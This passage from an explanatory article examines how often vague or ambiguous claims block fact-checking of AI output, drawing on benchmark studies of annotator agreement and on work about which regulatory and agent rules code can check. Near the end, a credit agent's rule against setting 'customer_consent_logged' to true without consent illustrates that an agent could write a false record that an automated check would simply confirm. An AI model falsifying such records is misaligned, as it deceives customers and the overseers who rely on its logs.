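Even that group mixes vague claims with underspecified ones. One example is the claim that the Japanese government allocates a "large" budget to scholarships for international students. Under the guidelines, the claim becomes checkable once it includes a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. A checker could then confirm the figure but might still have no way to decide whether it is large.

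The true share of vague claims could also be higher than 9.1%, because the researchers kept the "unevaluable" label only if all three annotators chose it. If two of them thought a claim unevaluable and the third found a page that seemed to support it, the final label was "supported". If the annotators were split between "supported" and "refuted", the majority decided. Annotators tend to disagree about borderline claims, so these rules probably gave some of those claims a settled verdict.

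*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a rule can matter. Two annotators with a degree in the relevant field decided whether each of 958 claims, taken from paragraphs by GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, was "scientifically check-worthy". Both said yes to 654. Their rates of agreement imply that both said no to roughly 85 and that they disagreed about the other 220 or so (kappa was only 0.29). The share not worth checking is therefore about 9% if both annotators must reject a claim, but 32% if one rejection is enough.

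The annotators marked some of the rejected claims "too vague", including one that hospital staff are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care. Another was that a certain type of image-recognition model leads to "more accurate representations", which drew the objection "more accurate than what?" Abu Ahmad and colleagues don't count how many claims were too vague. Annotators also disagreed about whether some factual claims were scientific, such as one about the Cynosarges, a gymnasium in ancient Athens.

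The design probably produced more vague claims than ordinary use would. The researchers requested a "generic" paragraph and ruled out the names of studies and researchers, which are some of the easiest details to check. They also chose the topics with the highest and lowest scores on automated checks instead of a random sample. Results varied widely by field. In engineering, 49% of claims failed to satisfy both annotators, compared with 20% in computing.

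How researchers extract claims also affects the count. In JSFactCheckBench, the model that split answers into claims also revised each claim to make it concrete and objectively verifiable. Claimify, a claim-extraction system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), makes similar changes. One sentence said that an explosion could spin a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify deleted "mind blowing" but kept the number. That deletion loses little because the number gives the speed. But when the vague phrase is the whole point, as in "belvarone was well tolerated", deleting it leaves nothing to check.

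Extraction can also make a clear statement look vague. One of the scientific claims read "These initiatives analyze decent work", and both annotators rejected it. A reader of the original paragraph could probably have seen which initiatives it meant.

### Debatable examples in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo and colleagues came closer to counting vagueness. Each of their 1,749 examples, drawn from 14 benchmarks, pairs a statement with a document and a recorded verdict on whether the document supports it. AI systems wrote many of the statements, but people wrote others.

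Four language models judged all the examples, and at least one of them disagreed with the recorded verdict in about 40% of cases. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind the dissenting verdicts was complete, logical and faithful to the document. Two human annotators reviewed each of the 344 examples that passed all three tests. They classed 159 (9.1% of all examples) as ambiguous, because they disagreed with each other or saw something debatable. The recorded verdict was wrong in 117 (6.7%), and the dissenting model was wrong in the other 68.

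Linguistic ambiguity was the main cause in 47 of the 159 ambiguous examples (29.6%), or 2.7% of the full set. One concerned an offensive tweet by the Irish betting company Paddy Power. A spokesperson said that it was a joke and that no offence was meant, and the statement to be checked was that the company had apologised. This looks like a genuine borderline case, because the spokesperson's words are known but it is unclear whether they amount to an apology.

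The other causes had less to do with vague words. The most common, at 37.7%, was context that the document left out or only hinted at. In another 20.1%, the annotator needed outside knowledge, for example that a certain phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish letter "ñ". Rounding and numerical precision accounted for 10.1%.

The 2.7% could be too high or too low as an estimate of vagueness. It includes words with several distinct meanings and sentences with two grammatical readings, which are not vagueness. But each example was assigned only one main cause, so vagueness that played a smaller part went uncounted. The annotators also never saw examples where all four models agreed with the recorded verdict, however vague the wording. The same search found 117 wrong verdicts, two and a half times the number of examples attributed to linguistic ambiguity of any kind, so mistakes in the answer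 key were the bigger problem.

### What a filter can hide

All these percentages cover only the examples left after an earlier filter removed about 42% of the raw set. Seo and colleagues asked a language model to sort statements into "verifiable", "ambiguous" and "unverifiable", and kept only the verifiable ones. They told the model to avoid "verifiable" if in doubt, and their definition of "ambiguous" included statements too vague to confirm or refute. The filter may therefore have removed many of the claims most likely to be borderline.

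The size of the effect depends on what the filter removed. Let *r* be the proportion of examples it removed, *v* the share of those that were borderline, and *k* the borderline share of the examples it kept. The share in the raw data is then

*s* = *rv* + (1 − *r*)*k*

With *r* = 0.42, and with the 2.7% as a rough stand-in for *k*, the answer could be almost anything:

| Borderline share of removed examples (*v*) | Borderline share of raw examples (*s*) |
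|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 43.6% |

Nobody has measured *v*. It may be low, because the model received each statement without its document. Seo and colleagues list ten of the rejected statements, all of which depend on something outside the sentence. One is that an unnamed "it" has a rating of 4.0 stars from three reviews, and another is that "the band" will be inducted anyway. A reader with the document could have identified both. But ten chosen examples are weak evidence about hundreds of others, and the filter was also meant to remove opinions, such as that vanilla is the best flavour.

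A reader could get either 47% or 1.6% from the same paper, depending on what they assume about the examples the filter removed. Counting all of them as vague, along with every example the annotators later called ambiguous, gives 47%. Assuming that none of them were borderline gives 1.6%.

The filter also removed far more statements from some benchmarks than from others. In a separate test on 100 statements from each, it removed 6 from Reveal, which consists of steps in AI reasoning, and 85 from RAGTruth, which consists of AI text based on supplied documents. Seo and colleagues wanted the remaining statements to be safely verifiable and accepted that the filter would discard some good ones. They also balanced the sample between supported and unsupported statements. For these reasons, they warn against applying their combined figure of 16% for ambiguous and mislabelled examples to the original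 benchmarks. Applying it to AI output in general would be even less safe.

Filtering had a similar effect on *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of AI claims in four languages. It began with 34,145 claims in 6,448 answers. Discarding whole answers that contained ambiguous claims or unreliable labels left 20,751 claims (60.8%) and raised agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922.

One ambiguous claim was enough to eliminate an answer, so the share of claims that were ambiguous could be well below 39.2%. If each of the 1,575 discarded answers contained just one, the share was 4.6%. The rule also removes long answers more often, because they have more chances to include an ambiguous claim. The discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims each, and the others 4.3. A benchmark filtered this way will make checking look easier than it is, especially for long answers.

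### Sentences with more than one reading

Claimify separately counts the sentences it cannot interpret with confidence. Metropolitansky and Larson tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which contained 6,490 sentences. Human annotators found a verifiable factual claim in 63% of the sentences. The other 37% included advice, speculation, opinions, general remarks and sentences that only introduced a list.

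After setting aside sentences with nothing to verify, Claimify checks the rest for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings, as in "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". AI may have advanced both areas at both companies, or one area at each. The context may show which reading is meant, for instance by mentioning that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use. If readers would still be unlikely to agree on one reading, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

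The share of sentences with this label was 2.4% when Claimify ran on DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% on GPT-4o and 5.4% on Mistral Large. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, although all three models processed the same answers.

These figures measure ambiguity and provide almost no information about vagueness. Claimify rejects very broad statements at the earlier stage, such as the claim that many archaeological discoveries have changed our understanding of human history. But it may accept an underspecified claim like "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which gives no period. Metropolitansky and Larson defend this by arguing that many texts give no dates, so a system that rejected every undated claim would be of little use.

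They also measured how often missing context changes the result of a check. A language model rewrote each extracted claim with as much context as possible. The researchers then searched for evidence on both versions and had a model decide whether the evidence supported each one. The two versions received different results in 11.5% to 13.5% of cases across four extraction methods and two search engines. Some of the differences may be due to the pages each search returned. Still, missing context looks like a more common problem than irresolvable ambiguity, and a checker who has the original answer can often supply the missing context.

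### The counts side by side

The shares below measure different quantities, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 2.7% figure comes closest to isolating vagueness, but it describes a heavily filtered set. A sound estimate of the claim share would require judging unfiltered claims in context and labeling borderline ones separately.

| Study | Population | Filter or selection | Label | Share |
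|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niwa and colleagues | 1,913 claims from eleven models | A model revised claims to make them verifiable | Unevaluable, by all three annotators | 9.1% of all claims; 4.8% of main claims |
| Luo and colleagues | 77,272 claims in investment memos | Claims the extraction system considered material | Not applicable | 12.4% |
| | | | Unverified | 7.4% |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | 958 scientific claims from two models | Topics with the highest and lowest automated scores | Not check-worthy | About 9% by both annotators; 32% by at least one |
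| Seo and colleagues | 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks | A model had removed about 42% of raw examples | Ambiguous for any reason | 9.1% |
| | | | Ambiguous mainly because of language | 2.7% |
| *MUCH* | 34,145 claims in four languages | The share is what the filter removed | In a discarded answer | 39.2% |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Sentences in 396 Copilot answers | A model had set aside sentences with nothing to verify | Cannot be disambiguated | 2.4% to 5.4% |

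## Why checkers disagree about the same claim

Vague wording can lead two careful people to reach different verdicts on the same claim. Two doctors could know every figure from the belvarone trial and still disagree about whether patients tolerated the drug well. Checkers also disagree because one of them missed something, they relied on different evidence, the claim left out a date or place, or they used different cutoffs between verdicts. Nobody has measured how much disagreement comes from vagueness alone. Researchers have found plenty that comes from other causes, and very close agreement about the clearest kinds of error.

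### What makes ordinary claims hard to judge

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement about everyday factual claims. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine into 10,722 claims, then compared them with Wikipedia passages, producing 51,369 claim-passage pairs. For each pair, at least two people judged whether the passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. If either of the first two chose "supports" or "refutes", three more people judged the pair.

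Glockner and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of judges:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among the judges, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha was 0.488, so the judges disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. The judges often knew which cases were doubtful. Among pairs with at least five judgements, alpha was 0.553 when nobody had marked the case as unclear and 0.206 when somebody had.

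The researchers then sorted 384 pairs by what made the verdict hard to reach, and estimated how much each difficulty lowered agreement.

| Difficulty | Example claim | Effect on alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | −0.65 |
| Underspecification | You cannot have a skunk as a pet | −0.61 |
| Probabilistic inference | It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | −0.56 |
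| Presupposition | The *Queen Anne's Revenge* was a real ship | −0.38 |
| Implicature (a hint that stops short of a statement) | Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | −0.30 |
| Unclear reference | Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office* | −0.30 |

Vagueness had the largest effect, although Glockner and colleagues emphasise underspecification and probabilistic inference in their summary. Their example of vagueness is ambiguous rather than vague. The annotators disagreed about whether Gibraltar coins "can" be spent because the word may mean that people manage to spend them or that the law allows it. The claim about keeping a skunk doesn't name a country, and the passage covered only Britain, where it is legal.

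Vagueness was probably not the main problem with the wisdom-teeth claim, although it contains the vague word "rare". According to the passage, most adults have four wisdom teeth and some have more. Three annotators thought this was enough to support the claim, and two did not. A figure for how many people have six would probably settle the matter, unless it was a borderline case of "rare".

The table doesn't show how much of the total disagreement each difficulty causes. An effect of −0.65 means that checkers agree much less when the difficulty is present, but the difficulty could still be rare. The researchers also chose the 384 pairs to cover both rare and common patterns of disagreement. Their statistical model, which also included length, negation and quantity words, explained 37% of the variation in agreement. The other 63% could come from anything else, including careless reading.

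Annotators also had to mark which sentences in a passage bore on the claim. In the pairs where the researchers could make the comparison, alpha for these choices was 0.565 among annotators who reached the same verdict, but 0.264 among all annotators of the same pair. People who reached different verdicts therefore often relied on different sentences. Some of them might have agreed if someone had pointed out what they overlooked.

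### Rewriting a disputed claim

If checkers disagree only because a claim is underspecified or ambiguous, rewriting it should end the disagreement. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) tested this on claims from the same dataset, mostly those with the most divided verdicts. An annotator rewrote each claim so that the passage clearly supported it. Another annotator judged the new version and could rewrite it again, for up to three rounds.

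Of the 1,501 claims in the final dataset, 762 (about half) needed between one and three edits before annotators agreed. The rest include claims that needed no edit and claims that annotators never agreed on.

Many of the edits were small. "You can get held back in 7th grade" became true once an annotator added "in certain countries". Another edit changed "The king of Cambodia does have power" to say that he has no political power but has had influence, which separates two meanings of "power".

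The experiment suggests that writers could often avoid a dispute by adding a few words. It does not show that these 762 items had a clear verdict all along. The annotators looked for a version of each claim that the passage supported and did not try to recover what the original writer meant, so a sharper claim may have replaced a borderline one without settling it.

It also shows that checkers can make mistakes when neither the claim nor the evidence is vague. As a screening question, candidates for the job had to revise the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get. The passage listed gold, platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond, the highest. Candidates named platinum as the highest award in 15% of the revisions and multi-platinum in another 6%, so about a fifth of the answers were wrong. These candidates had apparently stopped reading as soon as they knew that the original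 claim was false.

### Grey areas in AI summaries

People wrote the claims in those two datasets, but *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement about summaries written by ten language models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting AI errors, compared the summaries with the source texts and marked anything the source did not support.

Checkers usually label AI output either "consistent" or "hallucinated", meaning false or unsupported. Bao and colleagues thought this too crude, and divided unsupported material into three classes. "Unwanted" material contradicts the source or adds something with no basis. "Benign" material isn't in the source, but common knowledge or simple reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept it. Material is "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

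Annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.748 for the two clear classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when the researchers merged "benign" with "consistent", and to 0.58 when they also counted "questionable" as a separate class. Annotators evidently found it hard to agree on which cases were doubtful, and anyone counting borderline claims would probably have the same difficulty.

Even these figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to errors that even professionals can miss. Discussion can also produce agreement by pressuring people to give in, but the researchers encouraged annotators to keep their answers if they were confident.

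Averaged over the ten models, the most serious label was "questionable" on about 10% of the summaries and "unwanted" on about 56%. So clear errors were much more common than doubtful ones, even in a set that the researchers had built to be difficult. Neither percentage applies to AI summaries in general, because Bao and colleagues kept a source text only if automatic detectors had disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries, and some of the texts were designed to make models go wrong. The 10% also leaves out questionable material in summaries that contained something worse.

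### Agreement by type of error

Disagreement might be concentrated in certain types of error. *LongNovel* (2026), a dataset for testing whether AI systems can find mistakes in summaries of novels, provides some evidence. It includes errors that language models made unprompted and errors that other models were told to insert. Two researchers checked 204 of the summaries against the novels and recorded the types of error. Their kappa for whether a summary contained any error was 0.902.

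| Type of error | Number | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 22 | 1.000 |
| Fabricated event | 37 | 1.000 |
| Wrong relationship between characters | 14 | 1.000 |
| Wrong cause | 23 | 1.000 |
| Wrong person, place or organisation | 44 | 0.954 |
| Real event with wrong details | 48 | 0.914 |
| Reversed meaning | 16 | 0.875 |
| Events in the wrong order | 34 | 0.820 |

The reviewers agreed perfectly about wrong numbers and invented events, which are among the errors people fear most from AI systems. They agreed least about errors of time, but even there kappa was high, at 0.820. If they calculated it over all 204 summaries, they disagreed on about ten.

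Vagueness doesn't obviously explain those ten. To notice that two events are in the wrong order, a reader has to remember when each happened, and the two may be several chapters apart. Language models also struggled with this. GPT-5.2 found 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors of time. But the models were poor at finding wrong causes too, and the human reviewers agreed perfectly about those, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

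The study's design makes agreement look easier than it would be in practice. The reviewers saw each faulty summary next to an accurate one, which draws attention to the difference between them. *LongNovel* says that this method filters out ambiguous or overly subjective cases. The table is therefore good evidence that people agree about clear errors once they have found them, but it doesn't show how many errors are clear. The numbers are also small, and another pair of reviewers might rank the types differently.

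Agreement was just as close in a much larger set of AI answers. For a competition described in Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators judged 14,059 answers by 17 language models to 827 questions in Arabic, comparing each with a reference answer that experts had verified. Kappa was between 0.940 and 0.977 for every model. One question was about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945, which is when he graduated, but he studied in Damascus. Annotators could see from the reference answer that the model had accepted a false assumption.

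Again, the dataset's creators had removed unclear questions at the start. The reference answers don't necessarily account for the whole difference between 0.94 here and 0.488 for the Wikipedia claims, because the two studies used different measures and chance agreement depends on how common each verdict is. But we would expect a difference like this if much disagreement comes from leaving each checker to decide what counts as evidence and what would make the claim true.

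Alansari and colleagues also report that agreement fell as the labels became finer in a companion dataset, HalluTruthQA. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. The answers were no vaguer when annotators chose the narrow type, but they had more ways to differ. Some of the fall in FaithBench from 0.679 to 0.58 could have the same cause.

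### Errors that the first checkers missed

Checkers can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) took machine-written summaries of news articles from two established datasets, where experts had already judged whether each summary was accurate. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for errors in the summaries, quote each faulty phrase and give a reason. Two members of the team then rejudged 141 summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree.

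They overturned 100 of the original labels, but far more often in one direction than in the other:

| Original label | Cases reviewed | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 78 | 72 (92%) |
| Contains an error | 63 | 28 (44%) |

In the larger of the two datasets, a summary counted as accurate only if all three experts gave it full marks. The reviewers still found errors in 56 summaries that met this standard. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other.

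The simplest explanation is that the experts had overlooked errors that the models noticed. If the main problem had been borderline wording, we would expect a second look to change labels about equally in both directions, but it changed many from "accurate" to "error" and few the other way. A stricter standard on the second look could have had the same effect, though. Atasoy and colleagues gave the reviewers no detailed definition of a hallucination, and they think some of the conflicts arose because people had different ideas of what counts as one. The reviewers had also read the models' reasons before deciding, and an objection that points to a specific phrase can be persuasive even when it is trivial. A fairer test would use outside reviewers who didn't know which verdict came from a model.

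The reviewers initially disagreed on 12% of the cases from one dataset and 17% from the other. These were the hardest cases in the two datasets, so vagueness could explain some of the disagreements, but the researchers did not classify the reasons.

### How the grading scale adds disagreement

Professional fact-checkers often use scales with intermediate verdicts such as "mostly true". According to Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) found that experts often disagree, mainly about ambiguous or partly true claims.

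Language models followed a similar pattern in Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Lenz runs a fact-checking service, so it has an interest in showing that people should not rely on a single model's verdict. It gave 1,000 claims submitted by its users to five models that could search the web, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Each model had to choose between "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" and "false". All five gave usable verdicts on 997 of the claims.

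The models were unanimous on 37% of these. On another 40%, their verdicts were at most one grade apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". The gap was two grades or more on 23%, including 3% where one model chose "true" and another "false". Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Verdict of at least three models | Claims | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
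| Mostly true | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

A scale with more grades produces more disagreement by itself, though claims in the middle may well also be harder to judge. Suppose two checkers score the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and their scores always differ by five points. If the claims are spread evenly over the range and a line at 50 separates two verdicts, the checkers will disagree on about 5% of claims. With five equal grades there are four lines, and they will disagree on about 20%, even though their scores still differ by only five points. Unanimity is also harder to reach on a middle grade, because it has a line on both sides, while "true" and "false" have only one each.

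The lines between verdicts are vague. Lenz told the models that "mostly true" means largely accurate "with minor caveats or omissions", which leaves "minor" open to interpretation. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gave one of the three middle verdicts to 56% of claims, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 16%. Checkers can therefore disagree about a claim that contains no vague words. If a sentence gives the right date for a trial but the wrong number of patients, two checkers may agree on both facts and still differ over whether the sentence is "mixed" or "mostly false". Splitting the sentence into two claims would remove this disagreement.

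That can't explain why checkers split between "true" and "false" on 34 claims. Lenz lists 20 of them, and perhaps four are disputed mainly because of a vague word. One is that researchers have given "limited attention" to a question about how FIFA evaluates World Cup bids. Another is that chickens existed before chicken eggs, which is hard to settle partly because there was no clear first chicken. "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" looks ambiguous, since a country may have abolished legal ownership of people without making slavery a crime. But several of the 20 need only the right source. For example, anybody with the file could check whether a downloadable dataset contains a field called "required annual change".

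Some of the disagreement may also be random, because Lenz ran each model only once per claim. Disagreement about users' original wording could be greater, though, because Lenz had reworded the claims to remove emotional language and ambiguous phrasing. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show which models were right. People don't agree perfectly on such tasks either. Lenz cites a kappa of 0.619 for the human annotators of AVeriTeC.

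The models tended to disagree more when their confidence was lower. When all five rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, their verdicts were two or more grades apart on only 3% of claims. When at least one model gave a rating of 6 or lower, the figure was 54%. Gaps of this size were most common for health claims, at 30%, and least common for history, at 13%. Lenz suggests that health claims are more nuanced, but it did not sort the disagreements by cause, so the higher rate for health could come from vague wording, conflicting studies or missing details about the patients.

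## How many legal and company rules need judgment to apply

Checkers also have to decide whether AI output complies with laws and company policies, such as when a chatbot tells a customer that she is owed a refund or an AI system approves a loan. These rules often depend on words like "adequate", "material" and "reasonable", and they provide the best-measured evidence for treating vagueness as a widespread barrier.

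### Sorting 832 conditions

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked whether AI models can tell which rules a computer program could check. A few lines of code can check whether "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no program can settle whether "the disclosure is adequate". One rule can contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can check the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

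Rhodes called a condition decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer without interpretation, weighing of degree or value judgment. He had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) label 832 conditions as either decidable or needing judgment, with no option to hedge. Two hundred were clear cases of one kind or the other. The rest came from the European Union's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees brokers in the United States), the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit, and a set that Rhodes built as a control.

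Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases and 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA. The table shows how many conditions were contested, meaning the four models did not all choose the same label. The last column comes from a second run with fuller instructions.

| Source | Conditions | Contested | Contested with fuller instructions |
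|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA | 56 | 52% | 32% |
| Credit agent's rules | 73 | 33% | 33% |
| Constructed control set | 328 | 23% | 11% |

Most of the AI Act counts as "contested", meaning that models disagree about its conditions. But models can disagree for reasons other than a need for judgment, so this doesn't show that a fixed procedure couldn't check most of the Act.

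One reason the models disagree is that they differ on how checkable a condition must be to count as decidable. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions decidable, and Llama called 145 decidable. They largely agreed about which conditions were the most checkable, since 39 of GPT-4o's 41 were also on Llama's list. But the two models gave the same label to only 123 conditions, or 53%. Chance alone would produce about 42%, so kappa is only 0.20, the lowest of any pair. Even if all 41 had been on Llama's list, kappa would have been no higher than 0.23, because Llama's list was so much longer.

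The contested share also depends on the number of models. For the AI Act, it was 54% with three models and 65% with four. Adding a model can create disagreement but never remove it, so Rhodes treats his figures as lower bounds. It also means the figures depend partly on which models are used, since a single outlier could make almost every condition contested.

### How many contested conditions are checkable

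Rhodes had another model classify the regulatory conditions without seeing the panel's answers, and it labelled 153 of the 231 (66%) as decidable. The panel was unanimous on 89 conditions, of which about 41 were decidable by that model's labels. Subtracting these leaves about 112 decidable conditions among the 142 contested ones, or 79%. By these labels, most disputes arose because at least one model on the panel failed to recognise that a program could check the condition.

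The reference labels might also be wrong, since they came from a model, so Rhodes asked a person to sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. This person thought a fixed procedure could settle only 20 of them (38%). The models contested 34% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48, and all were too cautious. They classified 45% to 85% of the 20 decidable rules as needing judgment, but only 3% to 18% of the other 33 as decidable.

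The drop from 66% to 38% could have occurred even if the person was no stricter than the model, because the person sorted whole rules, and a rule needs judgment if any of its conditions does. If each condition independently has a two-thirds chance of being decidable without judgment, the chance for a whole rule is 44% with two conditions and 30% with three. A claim that some share of regulation "needs judgment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Only one person sorted the rules, so we also don't know whether other people would sort them the same way.

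### What fuller instructions changed

The models may have disagreed because Rhodes's instructions did not explain clearly enough what "decidable" meant. He tested this by adding a four-step procedure, five rules for boundary cases and eight worked examples to the instructions. He had committed beforehand to accepting this explanation if the contested share fell by more than five percentage points. It fell by 30.9 points for the AI Act and 19.6 for FINRA.

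Judged by the reference labels, the new agreement was often wrong. The panel became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that it had split on before, and its verdict matched the labels on 57.7% of them, compared with 88.8% of the conditions on which it had been unanimous from the start. The 71 conditions were harder, and a majority vote under the original instructions matched the labels on only 49.3% of them. The fuller instructions therefore helped a little, but calling all 71 decidable would have matched the labels on 74.6%.

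In 29 of the 30 errors, the panel agreed that a checkable condition needed judgment. When Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, the panel's new agreements were right 75.9% of the time, and it settled a partly different set of conditions. On the credit agent's rules, 12 conditions became contested and 12 others stopped being contested, so the contested share didn't change.

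### Model error or genuine doubt

Rhodes argues that most of the disagreement is model error. He reasons that if the conditions were truly doubtful, the models would hedge, no model would lean consistently in one direction, agreement would be poor everywhere, and each model would keep its label when a condition was reworded. He reports the opposite in each case.

Some of this is unconvincing. The models did not hedge, because their instructions forbade it. We would expect any vague word, including "decidable", to produce close agreement on clear cases and poor agreement on those in between. We would also expect a consistent lean from judges who draw the line in different places.

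The rewording test is better evidence. Rhodes added neutral phrases around each condition without changing its meaning. Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested conditions, compared with 5% of those the panel had agreed on. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. But the difference was small for Sonnet, and Llama changed its label more often on the uncontested conditions. A judge who is torn may also waver when the wording changes.

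The strongest sign of error is that GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions on the two sets of rules. It labeled only 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgment as decidable, but 71% of the credit agent's rules that needed judgment. The other three models also labeled a larger share decidable in the credit agent's rules. The 71% is inflated because Rhodes counted 20 mixed conditions as needing judgment, but GPT-4o still labeled the largest share decidable when he counted them as not needing it.

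One of the agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. Somebody has to read the conversation to check whether the customer consented, because the agent fills in the field itself and a program that read it would only confirm what the agent had written. Rules like this may have misled the models because they look as if a simple lookup could check them.

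Rhodes concedes that reasonable people would disagree about some contested conditions and that these have no correct label, but he doesn't estimate how many there are. The models on his panel are also several generations behind the best current ones. He added a small reasoning model, which classified 96% of the agent's conditions as decidable, but he notes that a model of that size can't show what a frontier system would do.

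Because he distrusts the labels, Rhodes proposes testing the check itself. A model writes the program that a condition seems to call for. The program must use only records that the agent can't alter, do more than repeat the condition, respond to changes in the relevant facts, and give the same result when the record is reworded. Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, 20 had programs that passed, and 17 of those 20 were decidable (85%). Trusting a unanimous panel would have admitted 41 conditions, of which 34 were decidable (83%). The extra tests therefore raised precision by only about two percentage points and missed half of the decidable conditions that unanimity would have found.

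### A condition that needs judgment and a case that is hard

Even if every condition were sorted correctly, we wouldn't know how often vagueness blocks a check, because a condition that needs judgment can have easy cases. "The disclosure is adequate" needs judgment because no fixed procedure covers every possible disclosure, but any reader can see that a blank page from a broker is inadequate. Rhodes himself notes that a condition of this kind can be "obvious to any person who reads it". In Hart's terms, the condition has a core of clear cases as well as a penumbra of doubtful ones.

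A question can also be clear but lack the evidence needed to answer it. For example, a fire may have destroyed the records that would show whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months.

If every condition comes up equally often, the share of checks that vagueness blocks is roughly

blocked share = conditions that need judgment ÷ all conditions × borderline cases ÷ all cases under those conditions

By the reference labels, 78 of the 231 regulatory conditions (34%) need judgment. If 10% of the cases under those conditions are borderline, vagueness blocks about 3% of all checks. If half are borderline, it blocks about 17%. Rhodes's labels don't show what share of cases is borderline.

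Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure that starts from cases. People, or models playing the part of people, say whether a policy permits and whether it prohibits each of several situations. One policy might be that students cannot use AI for their homework, and one situation might be a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The policy doesn't clearly prohibit this, but it doesn't say that she may do it either. The disagreement about a case is

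*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

where *x̄* is the average judgment that the policy permits it, from 0 to 1. The score *d* is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if opinion is evenly balanced. A policy's overall score is the average across cases.

Suppose raters apply "disclosures must be adequate" to ten cases, agreeing unanimously on nine and splitting evenly on the other. The policy's score is 0.1. If we keep only the case that split them, the score is 1, although the policy is the same. Dong and colleagues recommend realistic cases that provoke debate, and they had a model write situations that comply with one policy but break another. Choosing cases this way is sensible for comparing drafts of a policy, which is the only use they claim for the scores, but the scores can't show how often a policy is unclear in ordinary use.

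They also mention two studies of written rules in use. Clifford and others found that different interpreters of the same set of principles for an AI system agreed only 73% of the time. Hall and Paschal had a language model rate the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. When they compared a contract that later led to a dispute with one that did not, the disputed contract had the lower clarity rating about 75% of the time. Unclear wording evidently causes some disputes, but many contracts that looked clear also ended in dispute.

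### Rules that people sorted

The best evidence on how legal experts handle vague rules comes from *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts. In the first round of assessment, experts agreed 76% of the time on whether a clause was legally valid. Many disagreements involved laws with vague terms, which courts have to interpret and may later reinterpret. The experts discussed these terms and added the interpretations they agreed on to their guidelines.

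Vague terms therefore caused some of the experts' initial disagreements in the remaining 24% of cases. This is only a rough guide, because the experts may have agreed on other borderline clauses by chance. The new guidelines probably made their verdicts more consistent, but this can't be checked because only one expert assessed each clause in the full collection.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, offer the best counterweight to Rhodes. They went through the safety and security rules for three AI agents and decided which ones ordinary program code could enforce. An airline's rule that customers can't cancel a flight they have already taken is an example, because the program can look up the flight before it cancels anything. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%):

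| Rules | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Medical-records assistant | 34 of 57 (60%) |

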